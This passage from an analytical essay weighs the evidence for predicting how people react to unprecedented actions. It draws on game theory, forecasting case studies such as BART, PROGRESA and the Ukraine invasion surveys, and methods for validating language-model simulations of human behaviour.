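John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern offered a solution in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They gave Moriarty 100 points for catching Holmes, −50 if Holmes reaches the Continent, and 0 if Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover. Each man should then choose at random, with a 60% chance that Moriarty goes to Dover and a 60% chance that Holmes gets off at Canterbury. The chance that they meet is 48%. Even someone who knows this solution cannot say where Holmes will get off.

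The simplest game of this kind is matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the second player chooses by tossing the coin, and the first predicts heads with probability q. The prediction is right with probability

q × 1/2 + (1 − q) × 1/2 = 1/2,

whatever q is. No amount of data or intelligence can raise this above 50%. With n equally likely options, the limit is 1/n.

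Most people are bad at choosing randomly. People asked to invent a random sequence of coin flips typically switch between heads and tails about 60% of the time, whereas a fair coin switches 50% of the time. A predictor who always guessed a switch would therefore be right about 60% of the time. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a simple machine that used patterns in a person's earlier choices to predict the next one. It won about 53% of nearly 10,000 rounds of a game like matching pennies.

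These advantages help someone who plays thousands of rounds, but like the digital twins' slight edge over a coin toss, they do little for a plan that needs every prediction to be right. Hagelbarger's machine also needed a record of each player's earlier choices in the same game. And an organisation can randomise better than its members can, for instance by drawing lots each night to choose a guard's route.

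### Can someone always defy a prediction?

Scriven went further and claimed that some people would be unpredictable even without a coin. He called a person contrapredictive if proving the predictor wrong matters more to them than any difference between the options. Suppose such a person has all the predictor's information and enough time and computing power to work out what it implies. If it implied that they would choose option A, they would choose something else. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or none. Keeping the prediction secret does not help, because the person can work it out.

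The predictor can't succeed by working out what the person will do and then predicting the opposite, because the person can copy that step. However many times the predictor reverses the prediction, the person acts against the final version.

Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the person can both finish their calculations. To predict what the person will do, the predictor has to work out the person's calculation, while the person has to work out the predictor's. Suppose that each needs ten seconds more than the other has. If the person has 60 seconds, the predictor needs 70, but if the predictor has 70, the person needs 80. No pair of times allows both to finish. If only the predictor finishes, the prediction can succeed, and if only the person finishes, the predictor has to guess.

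Lewis and Richardson accept that for any given predictor there could be a person it cannot predict, but they deny that Scriven has shown there could be a person whom no predictor can predict. Giving the person unlimited time would not save Scriven's argument, because the predictor could have unlimited time too, and then both might calculate for ever. Their objection is convincing. It means that Scriven's argument does not establish a limit on all prediction, only that the side with more computing time and better information has an advantage.

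An AI system could have a large advantage in that contest, since it might simulate a person much faster than the person could simulate it. But the person can still decide by tossing a coin, which takes a second and requires no understanding of the AI. Lewis and Richardson treat this as a separate strategy, because it makes the person only as unpredictable as the coin.

Scriven notes that a predictor who acts on secret knowledge about an opponent may reveal it, and the opponent will then adapt. He therefore advises saving such knowledge until it can bring a very large gain. Someone who follows this advice will first use the knowledge when the stakes are highest, having had little chance to test it.

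Scriven's argument also does not cover everyone. Most passengers on the locked bus want to get home more than they want to prove the company wrong, and Scriven grants that his theorem does not apply to such people. They may be quite predictable for ordinary reasons, such as fear or tiredness. The argument is more relevant to people actively opposing the predictor, such as a rival company or an investigator.

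### Responses that nobody has invented

An opponent can also add to the list of options. In a Cold War example, Scriven supposes that the United States can defend one city with a 75% chance of success. If the Soviet Union might attack either of two cities, choosing which one to defend at random gives the defence a 37.5% chance. If it might attack any of five, the chance falls to 15%. The example assumes that the defenders know which five cities to consider.

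Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can scientifically predict the future growth of knowledge. Because knowledge affects history, he concluded that nobody can predict the whole course of history. For example, a person who could describe next year's invention in full detail would already have invented it. Likewise, a person who could fully describe a new way of resisting an unprecedented action would already have devised it.

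Popper accepted that social scientists can still predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. For example, a bank that introduces a new security check can safely predict that thieves will look for a way round it, even if it has no idea what they will find. Scriven similarly argues that confidence rises as a prediction becomes less specific. When a person has many options, it may be impossible to predict which one they will choose, but we can pick any one option and be fairly sure they won't choose it.

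A general prediction is enough for some plans but not others. If the bus company only needs to know whether passengers will try to get off without paying, it can probably find out from what people have done when trapped elsewhere. If it plans to block every way off the bus, it needs to know every method that anyone might think of. It could guard the doors, the windows and the roof hatch, and a passenger could still get off by ringing the depot, pretending to be the manager and telling the driver to open the doors. Only one passenger has to think of this, and thousands of others can copy it once the story is in the newspaper.

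## How have forecasts of reactions to unprecedented actions turned out?

Economists and governments have forecast how people would react to something new, and in a few well-documented cases we can compare the forecast with what people did. The best-known successes are economists' forecasts of how people would choose between ways of travelling, between school and work, and between schools. The best-known failures include Russia's expectations before it invaded Ukraine and Britain's before its first Covid-19 lockdown.

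### A railway that had not opened

In the early 1970s San Francisco was building a new electric railway, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART). The official forecast was that about 15% of journeys to work would be on BART. The economist Daniel McFadden tried to do better by modelling individual commuters. McFadden (2002) reports in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that his team forecast 6.3% and that the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%.

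The team surveyed commuters before the railway opened and estimated how much each feature of a journey mattered to them. In their model, the probability that a person chooses option i is

P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σ exp(Vⱼ),

where the sum covers all the person's options. V is a score that falls as an option's cost, travel time, walking and waiting increase, and that also depends on such things as how many cars the household has. Kenneth Train, who worked on the project, fitted one version to 771 commuters. In that version, ten more minutes of walking roughly halved the odds of choosing a bus over driving.

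Train calculated the time and cost of each commuter's journey by BART and added the railway to the formula as a new option. The formula already had weights for time and cost, so the model could predict how much commuters would use BART before anyone had ridden it.

The famous figure of 6.3% leaves out part of the forecast, however. Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models*, compared the model's predictions with the choices of commuters after BART opened. He then repeated the comparison without the option of walking to a BART station:

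| Way of getting to work | Predicted (%) | Actual (%) | Predicted without walking to BART (%) | Actual without walking to BART (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2 | 59.5 | 55.8 | 59.9 |
| Carpool | 21.0 | 21.6 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| Bus | 13.6 | 12.1 | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| BART, reached by bus or car | 4.8 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5 | 0.6 | – | – |

The last two columns show McFadden's published figures. With every option included, the model predicted that BART would carry 12.3% of commuters, but it carried 6.8%. That prediction was closer than the official 15%, but not by much. Train removed the option only after seeing that the prediction for it was wrong.

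The close match between 6.3% and 6.2% is also partly luck. Only about 630 commuters remained in the second comparison, so the 6.2% has a margin of sampling error of about two percentage points either way.

Train considered whether the error came from the formula, in which adding an option never changes the ratio between the probabilities of the others. Suppose someone drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time, and the company adds an identical blue bus. The formula gives each option a probability of one third, although the person would probably still drive half the time. The same flaw could inflate the forecast for BART. Train tried two models without this flaw, and they still overpredicted public transport use by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the original.

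A better explanation is that the model treated walking to BART like walking to a bus stop. A model fitted after BART opened showed that something besides cost and travel time made commuters less willing to walk to it. Train suggested that part of the remaining error came from faulty data on walking times, which made buses look easier to reach than they were. McFadden later wrote that his team had been "right for the wrong reasons" to some extent, because they had overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport.

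BART belongs on the third, or perhaps the fourth, rung of the ladder of novelty. Commuters still had to get to work, and they still disliked spending time and money on the trip. The forecast worked where the model already covered BART's features, but failed where BART had a feature that no earlier option had.

### Paying families to keep children in school

In the late 1990s Mexico began PROGRESA, a programme that paid families if their children attended school. The government introduced it as a randomised experiment, so economists could compare families offered the money with similar families who were not. Todd and Wolpin (2002), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, asked whether someone could have predicted the result without seeing any family receive a payment.

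They fitted a model of parents' decisions about schooling and having children, using only data from families outside the programme and from families in the programme before their payments began. None of these families was receiving a school subsidy at the time, but the wages their children could earn varied. A child who goes to school gives up those wages, so the variation could be used to estimate how families respond to the cost of schooling.

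This can stand in for a subsidy, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a family's parents earn 200 pesos a week and their child could earn 50. The family would have 200 pesos with the child at school and 250 with the child at work. A school subsidy of 20 pesos raises the first amount to 220. Another family gets no subsidy, but the parents earn 220 pesos and the child could earn 30, so it also has 220 with the child at school and 250 with the child at work. In general, a family with parental income y, child wage w and subsidy s faces the same choice as an unsubsidised family with parental income y + s and child wage w − s. If the two families choose alike, an economist can learn about the effect of the subsidy from families who never received it.

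The published version of the study, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), reports that the predicted effects tracked the experimental ones. This is stronger evidence than a match with held-out families under the old rules, because no family in the data used to fit the model had received the subsidy. But although Todd and Wolpin kept the experiment's results out of the fitting, they built the model after the experiment had taken place, so they could not make a forecast before anyone knew the answer.

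The subsidy was a new policy, but it affected a family's budget in a familiar way, like the tuition fee in Heckman and Vytlacil's work. That puts it on the third rung at most. The forecast depended on a structural relationship, because parents' goals and the way they weighed money against schooling had to stay the same. That relationship might have changed if parents had thought the payments were a trick, or if school attendance had become a sign of loyalty to the government.

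Todd and Wolpin then used the model to compare other possible subsidies. This is the validate-then-simulate approach, with an economic model instead of a language model. The model's match with the experiment supports its predictions about the other subsidies if they also act through the family budget.

### New school options in Boston

In Boston, families rank the public schools they want their child to attend, and the district assigns places. In 2013 the district considered several plans to change which schools each family could choose from. *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?* (2017) recounts that Parag Pathak and Peng Shi forecast the plans' effects at the request of the mayor and the district, and that their work led to the adoption of one plan. That plan changed the options of thousands of applicants.

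Pathak and Shi (2014) published updated forecasts in *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I* before the change took effect. They also said in advance what they would test, including how far children would travel and how many would be left without a place. The BART and Mexican comparisons don't offer the same protection against adjusting a model after the results are known.

In the final evaluation in *How well do structural demand models work?* (Pathak and Shi, 2021), the models did not consistently beat a much simpler rule of thumb, mainly because they mispredicted who would apply. When given the applicants' actual characteristics, the models consistently did better than the rule. Refitting them to choices made after the reform did not make them significantly more accurate, which suggests that families' preferences had hardly changed.

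A forecaster can therefore understand people's choices and still make a bad forecast. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 70% of families living near a school will rank it first. If it expects 200 such families to apply and 300 do, it will forecast 140 first choices instead of the actual 210. Likewise, someone who knows how each guard would react to an intruder still has to predict which guards will be on duty.

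Boston's reform reached the second or third rung. Families ranked schools before and after it, and the reform gave them no reason to change their minds about what makes a school good. These conditions were about as easy as a planner could expect when forecasting an untried policy, but the full forecasts still did not reliably beat a rule of thumb.

### Surveys of Ukrainians before the invasion

In early February 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine on the 24th, Russia's security service, the FSB, commissioned surveys of people in Ukraine. Nick Reynolds and Jack Watling described the results in *Ukraine Through Russia's Eyes*, an article published in the first days of the war by RUSI, a British defence think tank. The Ukrainian authorities gave them the survey documents and so controlled what they saw, although Reynolds and Watling say they took reasonable steps to check that the documents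 were genuine.

Only 27% of respondents trusted the presidency, 11% trusted parliament and 8% trusted political parties. When asked about resisting an invasion, 40% said they would not defend Ukraine, and about half of those said they would "adapt and survive". People in the south and east were more likely to say they would not fight.

Other answers were less encouraging for an invader. Of the respondents, 68% trusted Ukraine's army and 51% believed it could repel an invasion. Reynolds and Watling worried that this belief was far from the judgement of professional analysts, and wrote that Russia was capable of defeating Ukraine's forces. But by early April the Russian army had withdrawn from the region around Kyiv, so the respondents had been closer to the truth than the analysts, at least about the capital.

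It is harder to establish how Russia's leaders read the surveys. Reynolds and Watling could only say what the surveys would have implied if the planners had taken them seriously. They noted that Vladimir Putin's speech before the invasion described Ukraine's failures of government much as the survey results did. A later RUSI report, as summarised in Euromaidan Press' *Russia had a secret plan to wipe Ukraine* (2022), confirms that the FSB used extensive surveys to plan the occupation. The FSB reportedly assured Putin that Ukrainians would welcome the removal of their leaders and that victory would take only a few days.

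The surveys did not justify that conclusion, because people who distrust their politicians do not necessarily want a foreign army to replace them. Even if all the respondents answered honestly and never changed their minds, most had not ruled out defending the country. The FSB's leaders may have given Putin the interpretation they thought he wanted, in which case the failure was partly dishonesty rather than poor prediction.

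A more careful reader would still have been relying on how people felt in peacetime about a possible invasion. About 90% of respondents knew of the Russian build-up, but most did not think it would necessarily lead to an invasion. RUSI's article concludes that the surveys may have measured opinion accurately and still been little help in predicting how it would change after an attack. The FSB had data on social trends going back to 2006, but more years of peacetime data could not have solved this problem.

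Reynolds and Watling did better by drawing on other wars. They pointed out that people under air attack have often come to hate the attacker and become more determined to resist, and that military casualties can have a similar effect if resistance does not look hopeless. They expected occupation to be very difficult. Their prediction about the general direction of people's feelings held up well.

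The invasion belongs on the fifth rung because it changed what Ukrainians believed about Russia, their own government and one another. But it had partial precedents. Russia had seized Crimea in 2014 with almost no armed resistance, which may have misled its planners about the rest of Ukraine. They had also prepared for years. RUSI's *Preliminary Lessons from Russia's Unconventional Operations* (2023) describes a network of agents that Russia had built in Ukraine to help it occupy and annex the country.

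The war's outcome is an imperfect test of a forecast about Ukrainian attitudes, because it also depended on how well the Russian army fought and how much help Ukraine received. Russia also misjudged this help. According to Euromaidan Press, Russia had expected to invade without significant international interference.

### Would people obey a lockdown?

In March 2020 the British government had to decide when to tell people to stay at home. No British government had ever asked this of the whole population, although Italy and parts of China had already done so. Officials worried that starting too early could cause "behavioural fatigue", meaning that people would tire of the restrictions and stop following them, perhaps just when they mattered most.

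In a written statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), a witness attributes the initial delay partly to this fear. The witness connects it to "nudge", an approach to policy that changes people's surroundings to make the desired behaviour the easiest. The witness thinks this approach treats the public as part of the problem and as people who can't be trusted to act reasonably.

The Behavioural Insights Team, the best-known advocate of nudging, gives a different account. The Team, which began as a unit inside the British government, says it was "fairly confident" that people would encourage each other to do the right thing. It also recalls that Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, used the phrase "behavioural fatigue" at a press conference and said that behavioural science was part of the science behind the policy. So the dispute is partly about who gave the advice. The Team's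 account deserves limited weight on that question because the Team wrote it after the event and has a reputation to defend.

Most people complied with the first lockdown, which began on 23 March. That is evidence against the pessimists, but it does not show what would have happened if the lockdown had started two weeks earlier. By late March people had seen more deaths in the news, and fear may have made them more willing to stay at home.

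The forecast was also too vague to score, because it didn't specify how far compliance had to fall, or by when, to count as behavioural fatigue. The Behavioural Insights Team, crediting the psychologist Stephen Reicher, points out that people can grow tired of a hard task without giving it up, as runners do. A forecaster who correctly predicted that people would find a lockdown exhausting could therefore still be wrong that they would break the rules.

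Compliance is especially hard to forecast when it depends on what people expect others to do. Suppose that half the population will stay at home whatever happens, 10% never will, and the other 40% will only if they expect more than 60% of people to comply. Then 90% of the population stays at home if that 40% expects enough compliance, and only 50% if it doesn't. Because the same attitudes can lead to either result, a forecaster couldn't predict which from a survey of people's own fears and habits.

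The lockdown, like the invasion, reached the fifth rung. It changed what people thought the government could demand, how dangerous they believed the disease was, and what they expected from their neighbours.

### Social scientists and the first year of the pandemic

The lockdown forecasts came from a few advisers working under pressure. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes a much larger test. In May 2020, 86 teams of scientists received 39 months of past data and predicted social trends in the United States for each of the next 12 months. The 12 trends included life satisfaction, support for the two main parties, political polarisation and racial bias. In November, 120 teams predicted the following six months using data that now included the start of the pandemic.

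The Collaborative compared the teams with three simple statistical methods: the historical average, a random walk, and a straight line fitted to past data. The scientists were significantly better than all three methods for only one of the 12 trends in the first round and five in the second. In the first round, they also did no better than 802 members of the public for eight of the trends. The scientists' confidence in a forecast was unrelated to its accuracy.

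The Collaborative measured accuracy with a ratio:

scaled error = (average error of the forecast) ÷ (average change from one month to the next in the past data).

A score of 1 means the forecast was as accurate as assuming, in ordinary times, that next month will be the same as this one. The scientists' average was worse than 1 for nine trends in the first round. This is partly because the test was demanding, as the past data came from before the pandemic and the forecasts covered its first year. But the statistical methods were tested on the same year and usually did about as well as the scientists.

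Many teams seem to have started from the last few months of data and expected too little change. Their errors were larger in the first six months, when several trends moved unusually, than in the next six, when some began to return to normal. A forecaster who assumed no change would therefore have looked more accurate in the second half of the year without understanding the trends any better.

For November 2020 to April 2021, teams that took part in both rounds reduced their average scaled error from 2.54 in their May forecasts to 1.99 in their autumn forecasts. Their updated forecasts were no more accurate than those of teams that joined in November, so the improvement probably came from seeing how people had behaved so far in the pandemic rather than from practice.

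Teams with a member who had published research on a trend were somewhat more accurate, as were teams that used past data and simple models. Forecasts based only on theory or intuition were no better than the public's. This test is only partly comparable to the other cases because the teams were predicting slow-moving averages in a country hit by many events at once, not the response to a single action.

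### How far the pattern goes

In these cases, forecasts did better when people faced a familiar kind of choice on new terms, such as a commute with one more option or schooling at a lower cost. They did worse when the action changed people's loyalties, fears or expectations of what others would do. This may be because goals and habits often stay the same when the options change, while beliefs about an attacker or an emergency do not.

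But some of the difference between the successes and failures may be due to how the forecasts were made rather than to the novelty of the action. The economists had detailed data and predicted numbers that anyone could check. The governments relied on vaguer judgements, and the FSB had strong reasons to please its leader.

There are also exceptions in both directions. If Russia's planners expected little resistance in Crimea, they correctly predicted the response to an action on the fifth rung. And forecasts of familiar choices, such as whether to take a train, can be very bad. Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit* describes a 1989 study by Don Pickrell of all ten federally funded rail projects then operating in the United States. Forecast ridership exceeded actual ridership by 65% on average. Pickrell's sample is more informative than BART alone because it includes every project in its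 group, whether or not anyone remembers the forecast.

Famous cases can suggest why forecasts fail, but not how often, because they are a selected sample. McFadden's forecast is famous because it seemed accurate, and Russia's because the result was disastrous. Suppose that half of 100 forecasts are accurate, and that textbooks mention 20 of the accurate ones but only five of the others. A student who counted the textbook examples would conclude that 80% of such forecasts succeed, while a journalist who collected only disasters would conclude that most fail.

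These forecasts also came from people and econometric models, not modern AI systems. A language model is trained on accounts of far more wars and epidemics than any adviser in the Kremlin or Whitehall has read about, and might have given more weight to the history that Reynolds and Watling used. Asking one now how Ukrainians would respond to an invasion would not test this, because it could answer from accounts of the war itself.

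## What evidence could justify trusting a prediction about an unprecedented action?

The best evidence for a prediction about people is a sample of what people did in the same situation. Nobody has such a sample for an unprecedented action, so a planner has to rely on less direct checks.

### Correcting a model with human data

Hullman and colleagues, drawing on work by Ludwig and others, give two conditions under which a researcher could safely use a model's answers in place of people's. First, the model must not have been trained on any of the scenarios the researcher wants to generalise to. Second, the model's errors must not distort the particular quantity the researcher is estimating, as they did in the charitable donations example. Confirming the second condition would require human responses from the new setting, and a researcher who had those would have little need for the simulation.

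Statistical calibration does not require the model to be accurate. The researcher collects responses from a sample of people in the setting of interest and has the model predict the same people's responses. The average gap then corrects the model's estimate for a much larger simulated sample:

corrected estimate = average prediction in the large sample + (average human response − average prediction for the same people).

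Suppose the bus company wants to know what share of passengers would buy a season ticket. The model predicts that 40% of 100,000 simulated passengers would. The company then offers the ticket to 400 real passengers. The model predicted that 42% of them would buy it, but 52% do. Adding this difference of 10 percentage points to the original 40% gives a corrected estimate of 50%. This is slightly below the 52% in the sample because the model predicted that these 400 passengers would be slightly more likely than average to buy the ticket.

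The method assumes that the 400 people come from the same population as the simulated passengers, or that the company knows how to reweight them. It also assumes that the model was not trained on their responses. If both assumptions hold, the estimate will be right on average over many samples, even if the model predicts poorly, though any one sample can still give a wrong estimate.

So far the gains have been modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The predictions improved precision no more than adding 1,275 people would have. A proportionally similar gain would reduce the bus company's margin of error from about 4.9 percentage points to 4.6, so nearly all of the estimate's reliability would still come from the 400 people.

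The company has no comparable group of 400 people for the locked bus. It could reuse the 10-point correction from the season ticket, but that would be unreliable because models' errors vary so much from one kind of task to another. Hullman wrote in a blog post that "for brand new scenarios we're stuck with heuristic approaches", meaning approaches without a statistical guarantee.

The company could still ask 400 passengers what they would do if a driver locked the doors. Calibration would then give a good estimate of what passengers say they would do. But that may reveal little about what people actually do, as the surveys of Ukrainians before the invasion show.

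### Predictions made before the data exist

Anthis and colleagues encourage researchers to preregister a model's predictions alongside those of human experts. They also note that the published results of the large test on 70 survey experiments do not include GPT-4's performance on the effects that people found hard to predict. Those cases matter most to someone considering an unprecedented action, because an average over all the effects may mostly reflect the easy ones.

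*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports a preregistered test on 22 candidate questions for a survey of residents. Nine were completely new, meaning no earlier wave of the survey had used either the question or its answer scale. The simulated rankings were informative, but the spread of simulated answers differed significantly from the real spread for most questions, and for all but two when the model was not fine-tuned.

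The model also overestimated how much residents knew. It predicted that 4% of them would know nothing about the subject of one question, but the actual figure was 56%. An error like this could be serious when predicting reactions to an unprecedented action. A model trained on a lot of transport law may predict that passengers will tell the driver he is breaking it, when most of them don't know whether he is.

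An AI's good record on preregistered predictions is strong evidence that it will do well on more questions of the same kind. How useful that record is to someone planning an unprecedented action depends on whether the questions were as new to people as the action would be.

### Testing a model on past firsts

To test whether a language model could have predicted how Ukrainians would respond to the invasion, researchers need a model that has never read about the invasion. Backtesting means asking a model to predict a past event as if from an earlier date. Researchers often score the answers by squared error, which is the square of the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

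The easiest method is to tell a current model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with nine models and 477 forecasting questions, some settled before the models' training data ended and others afterwards. The instruction should have made the models perform about equally well on both groups, but it closed only 48% of the gap in performance. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, where most unprecedented actions of interest would fall.

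The later questions might simply have been harder. To check, the researchers tested two models on questions settled in late 2024, before one model's training data ended and after the other's. The first model's average error was 0.136 and the second's was 0.204, although the two had done about equally well on questions that were new to both. The models' reasoning hardly ever mentioned later events, even though knowledge of those events improved the forecasts, so reading it did not expose the problem.

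Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, explain why leakage does the most damage when the outcome was a surprise. Suppose that leaked knowledge moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from the honest forecast to the true outcome. If the honest forecast's squared error is b, the leak reduces it by

b × w(2 − w).

For example, suppose a model without leaked knowledge would have given a 10% chance to something that then happened, for an error of 0.81. Slight leakage, with w = 0.3, raises the forecast to 37% and cuts the error to about 0.40. If the model would have forecast 90% without the leak, its error would have been 0.01, so even complete leakage could reduce it by only 0.01. Models also memorise an outcome better when more people have written about it. Famous firsts are often both surprising and heavily covered, so a backtest on them can be very misleading.

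Zhang and Stadie also found a flaw in the usual check for leakage, which compares a model's scores on questions settled before and after its training data end. Four of five leading models failed the check even when every question had been settled after that date, so the answers could not have been in the training data. The models did better on the earlier questions because their training data were less out of date for those questions. Telling this effect apart from leakage requires outside information, such as the scores of a comparable model whose training ended earlier. Using better methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage at the dates they tested in five models whose scores had looked suspicious.

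*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may know about events up to a few months after its stated training cutoff.

A more thorough solution is to train a model only on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text published before 1930. Researchers could ask it how Americans would react if the president closed every bank in the country, as Franklin Roosevelt did in March 1933. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested several such models on 2,344 historical events and found that they generally lacked knowledge of events after their cutoffs. The paper cautions that a model's failure to recall later events is weak evidence of a clean cutoff unless the model can recall earlier ones.

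*Chronologic* (2026) describes the drawbacks of this approach. Old text is scarce and records a biased sample of how people behaved, and a model trained on it may make the people of that time seem more alike than they were. A planner would also consult a modern model, and Talkie's success or failure is weak evidence about a model that differs in size and training data.

If researchers overcame all this, they might find that a modern model correctly predicted the reactions to ten out of ten past unprecedented actions. If those ten were a random sample of all such actions, and the next action belonged to the same group, the researchers could be 95% confident that the model's success rate was at least 74%, because a model with a 74% success rate would get all ten right only about 5% of the time. With eight correct out of ten, the lower bound falls to 49%. But the sample would not be random,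 since researchers will choose actions that people remember. They also know the outcomes when they write the questions, so their wording can give the model hints. For example, asking whether an occupied population will blow up its own bridges suggests a reaction the model might not otherwise have considered.

### A range instead of a number

The economist Charles Manski recommends reporting the whole range of answers that the data and credible assumptions allow, instead of adding assumptions until only one answer is left. Suppose 80% of the bus company's passengers paid when a driver asked for an unexpected £2 surcharge, and the company now wants to know what share would pay £2 to get off a locked bus.

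| What the company assumes | Share who would pay |
|---|---|
| Passengers will respond exactly as they did to the surcharge | 80% |
| Locking the doors makes nobody more willing to pay, and makes at most 15% of passengers refuse who would otherwise have paid | 65–80% |
| Locking the doors makes nobody more willing to pay | 0–80% |
| Nothing | 0–100% |

Stronger assumptions give a more precise but less credible conclusion, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. Even the assumption in the third row could be wrong, since a passenger who refused an ordinary surcharge might still pay to escape if frightened.

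More data on the surcharge would make the 80% more certain, but would not narrow the ranges that follow from weaker assumptions. Zhang and Stadie derive a similar range for leakage. If a model's average squared error in a backtest is 0.11, the scores alone show only that its error without leakage is between 0.11 and 1, however many questions the researchers add.

A wide range can still settle a decision. If the company's plan fails unless every passenger pays, a range of 0–80% is enough to reject it. If the plan works whenever at least 60% pay, the range of 65–80% supports it but the range of 0–80% does not. The decision then depends on whether locking the doors would put off more than 20% of passengers, and the company has no evidence about this.

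### Disagreement and agreement between models

A planner can ask several models the same question, or ask one model in several ways. This requires no human data, so it works even for an action nobody has taken. If the answers differ widely, some must be wrong.

Small changes to a prompt can greatly change how a model behaves. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had language models play ten rounds of a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. They described the same player to the models in different formats, such as a paragraph or a table. Changing the format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, while the same change moved another model's rate by only one point. Models can also respond differently to new information. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026)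 found that different models' belief changes were only weakly correlated.

Ye and colleagues argue that a claim based on a simulation should be no stronger than the checks on its robustness, and that claims about policy need the strictest checks. Passing these checks is necessary but not enough, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

Several models can also share a mistake, especially if they learned from similar text. If k models' errors are equally large on average and any two have a correlation of ρ, averaging their predictions is only as good as averaging

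k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent models. With a correlation of 0.6, ten models are worth about 1.6 independent ones, and a thousand are worth less than 1.7.

Nobody knows how strongly different models' predictions correlate for reactions to unprecedented actions. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) found that models whose training ended at about the same time did not converge when they scored the same company earnings calls, so agreement between models may carry some information. But in the 11–20 game most of the advanced models differed from people in the same way, so a planner who consulted only the models would have mistaken a shared error for confirmation.

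### Trials and staged introduction

The most direct way to learn how people react to an unprecedented action is to try it on a small scale. The company could lock the doors of one bus, then ten, then a hundred, so that each stage provides a precedent for the next.

A trial also makes calibration possible. Suppose the company chooses at random which buses take part but can observe only some passengers. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* shows how to combine those observations with a model's predictions for all of them, so that the estimated treatment effect becomes more precise without becoming biased.

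Small trials can easily miss rare reactions. If all 50 passengers on the first bus pay quietly, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6% of passengers would resist. Among 10,000 passengers, that could still mean nearly 600 people. Other reactions appear only when the action is repeated on a large scale. The council might ignore one locked bus but ban the company if it locked a hundred, and people are unlikely to organise a boycott over a single incident.

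The trial also warns passengers, who will have heard about the first locked bus by the time the company locks the tenth. This helps if the company intends to announce the policy anyway, because it wants to know how forewarned passengers behave. But if the plan depends on surprise, the early buses spoil the test by warning later passengers.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that researchers can partly check a simulation of a large social system by testing some of its components on people. For example, the company could charge passengers as they leave with the doors open, and separately see how they react when a driver keeps the doors shut for a minute because of traffic. These separate tests would reveal less about the plan, because passengers might react to the two together in a way that neither test predicts.

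### From everyday behaviour to emergencies

Some officials already use simulations for events they have never seen. For *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) worked with a university's emergency team for about 16 months. They first simulated how misinformation might spread among 100 students during a campus lockdown. The officials doubted that the simulation would be useful because they could not compare it with real behaviour.

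The researchers turned to the annual graduation ceremony, held in a stadium. Watching the crowd leave in May 2025, they found that their simulation had left out family and friends, who made up more than half of those present. The worst congestion formed where students went to find them. The researchers added the families, bringing the simulation to nearly 13,000 people. The officials judged that it now matched an ordinary ceremony, including the 20 minutes the crowd took to leave, and began to use it for severe weather and bomb threats.

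In the severe-weather simulation, opening an unused exit cut by 23% the time it took 80% of the crowd to leave, while moving the volunteers who direct the crowd made little difference. The university began a feasibility review of the exit. The emergency team also adopted different procedures for different emergencies and new guidance for the volunteers.

Li, Das and Shirado call this process a "trust bootstrap", because trust gained in everyday scenarios extends to new ones. The term describes how the officials came to trust the simulation, but does not show that they were right to. The researchers had revised the simulation after watching the crowd, so the match was not an independent test. They also acknowledge that they never observed people under a real threat. A crowd that leaves calmly after a ceremony may behave quite differently during a bomb threat. The researchers also acknowledge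 that they did not test whether the new procedures make anyone safer.

The officials' decisions were still reasonable because they did not depend on the simulation being exactly right. An extra exit near a known bottleneck will probably help a crowd whether it is calm or frightened, and the university can close the exit if it causes problems. Li, Das and Shirado suggest that simulations are most useful to officials who can observe a recurring baseline and change something within their control. They cite national security strategy as a field that often lacks these conditions.

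### Using simulations to explore

Anthis and colleagues defend a similarly limited use. They argue that researchers can already use simulated humans for pilot studies and exploring ideas, where a mistake usually does less harm than it would in a final conclusion. They consider replacing human studies altogether much harder, especially where no human study is possible, as with a large change in government policy.

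They argue that even if language models can only interpolate between cases in their training data, those data may grow to cover much of the behaviour that social scientists want to explain, including some that no scientific dataset has recorded. This is a fair reply to the view that models will always be useless for new situations, but it gives a planner no way to tell whether the data already cover a particular action.

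Simulations can be useful for exploration even without accurate probabilities. If one simulated passenger in a thousand climbs out through the roof hatch, the company has learned of a possibility it can investigate. In *Validating language models as study participants*, Hullman recommends using models this way, to question a researcher's expectations instead of confirming them. The company can conclude much less if no simulated passenger finds a way out, because the model may just have missed one. Hullman and colleagues cite Messeri and Crockett's warning about an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists believe they have explored every possibility when they have explored only those that suit the model.

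The table gives the strongest claim that each kind of evidence can support about an unprecedented action.

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
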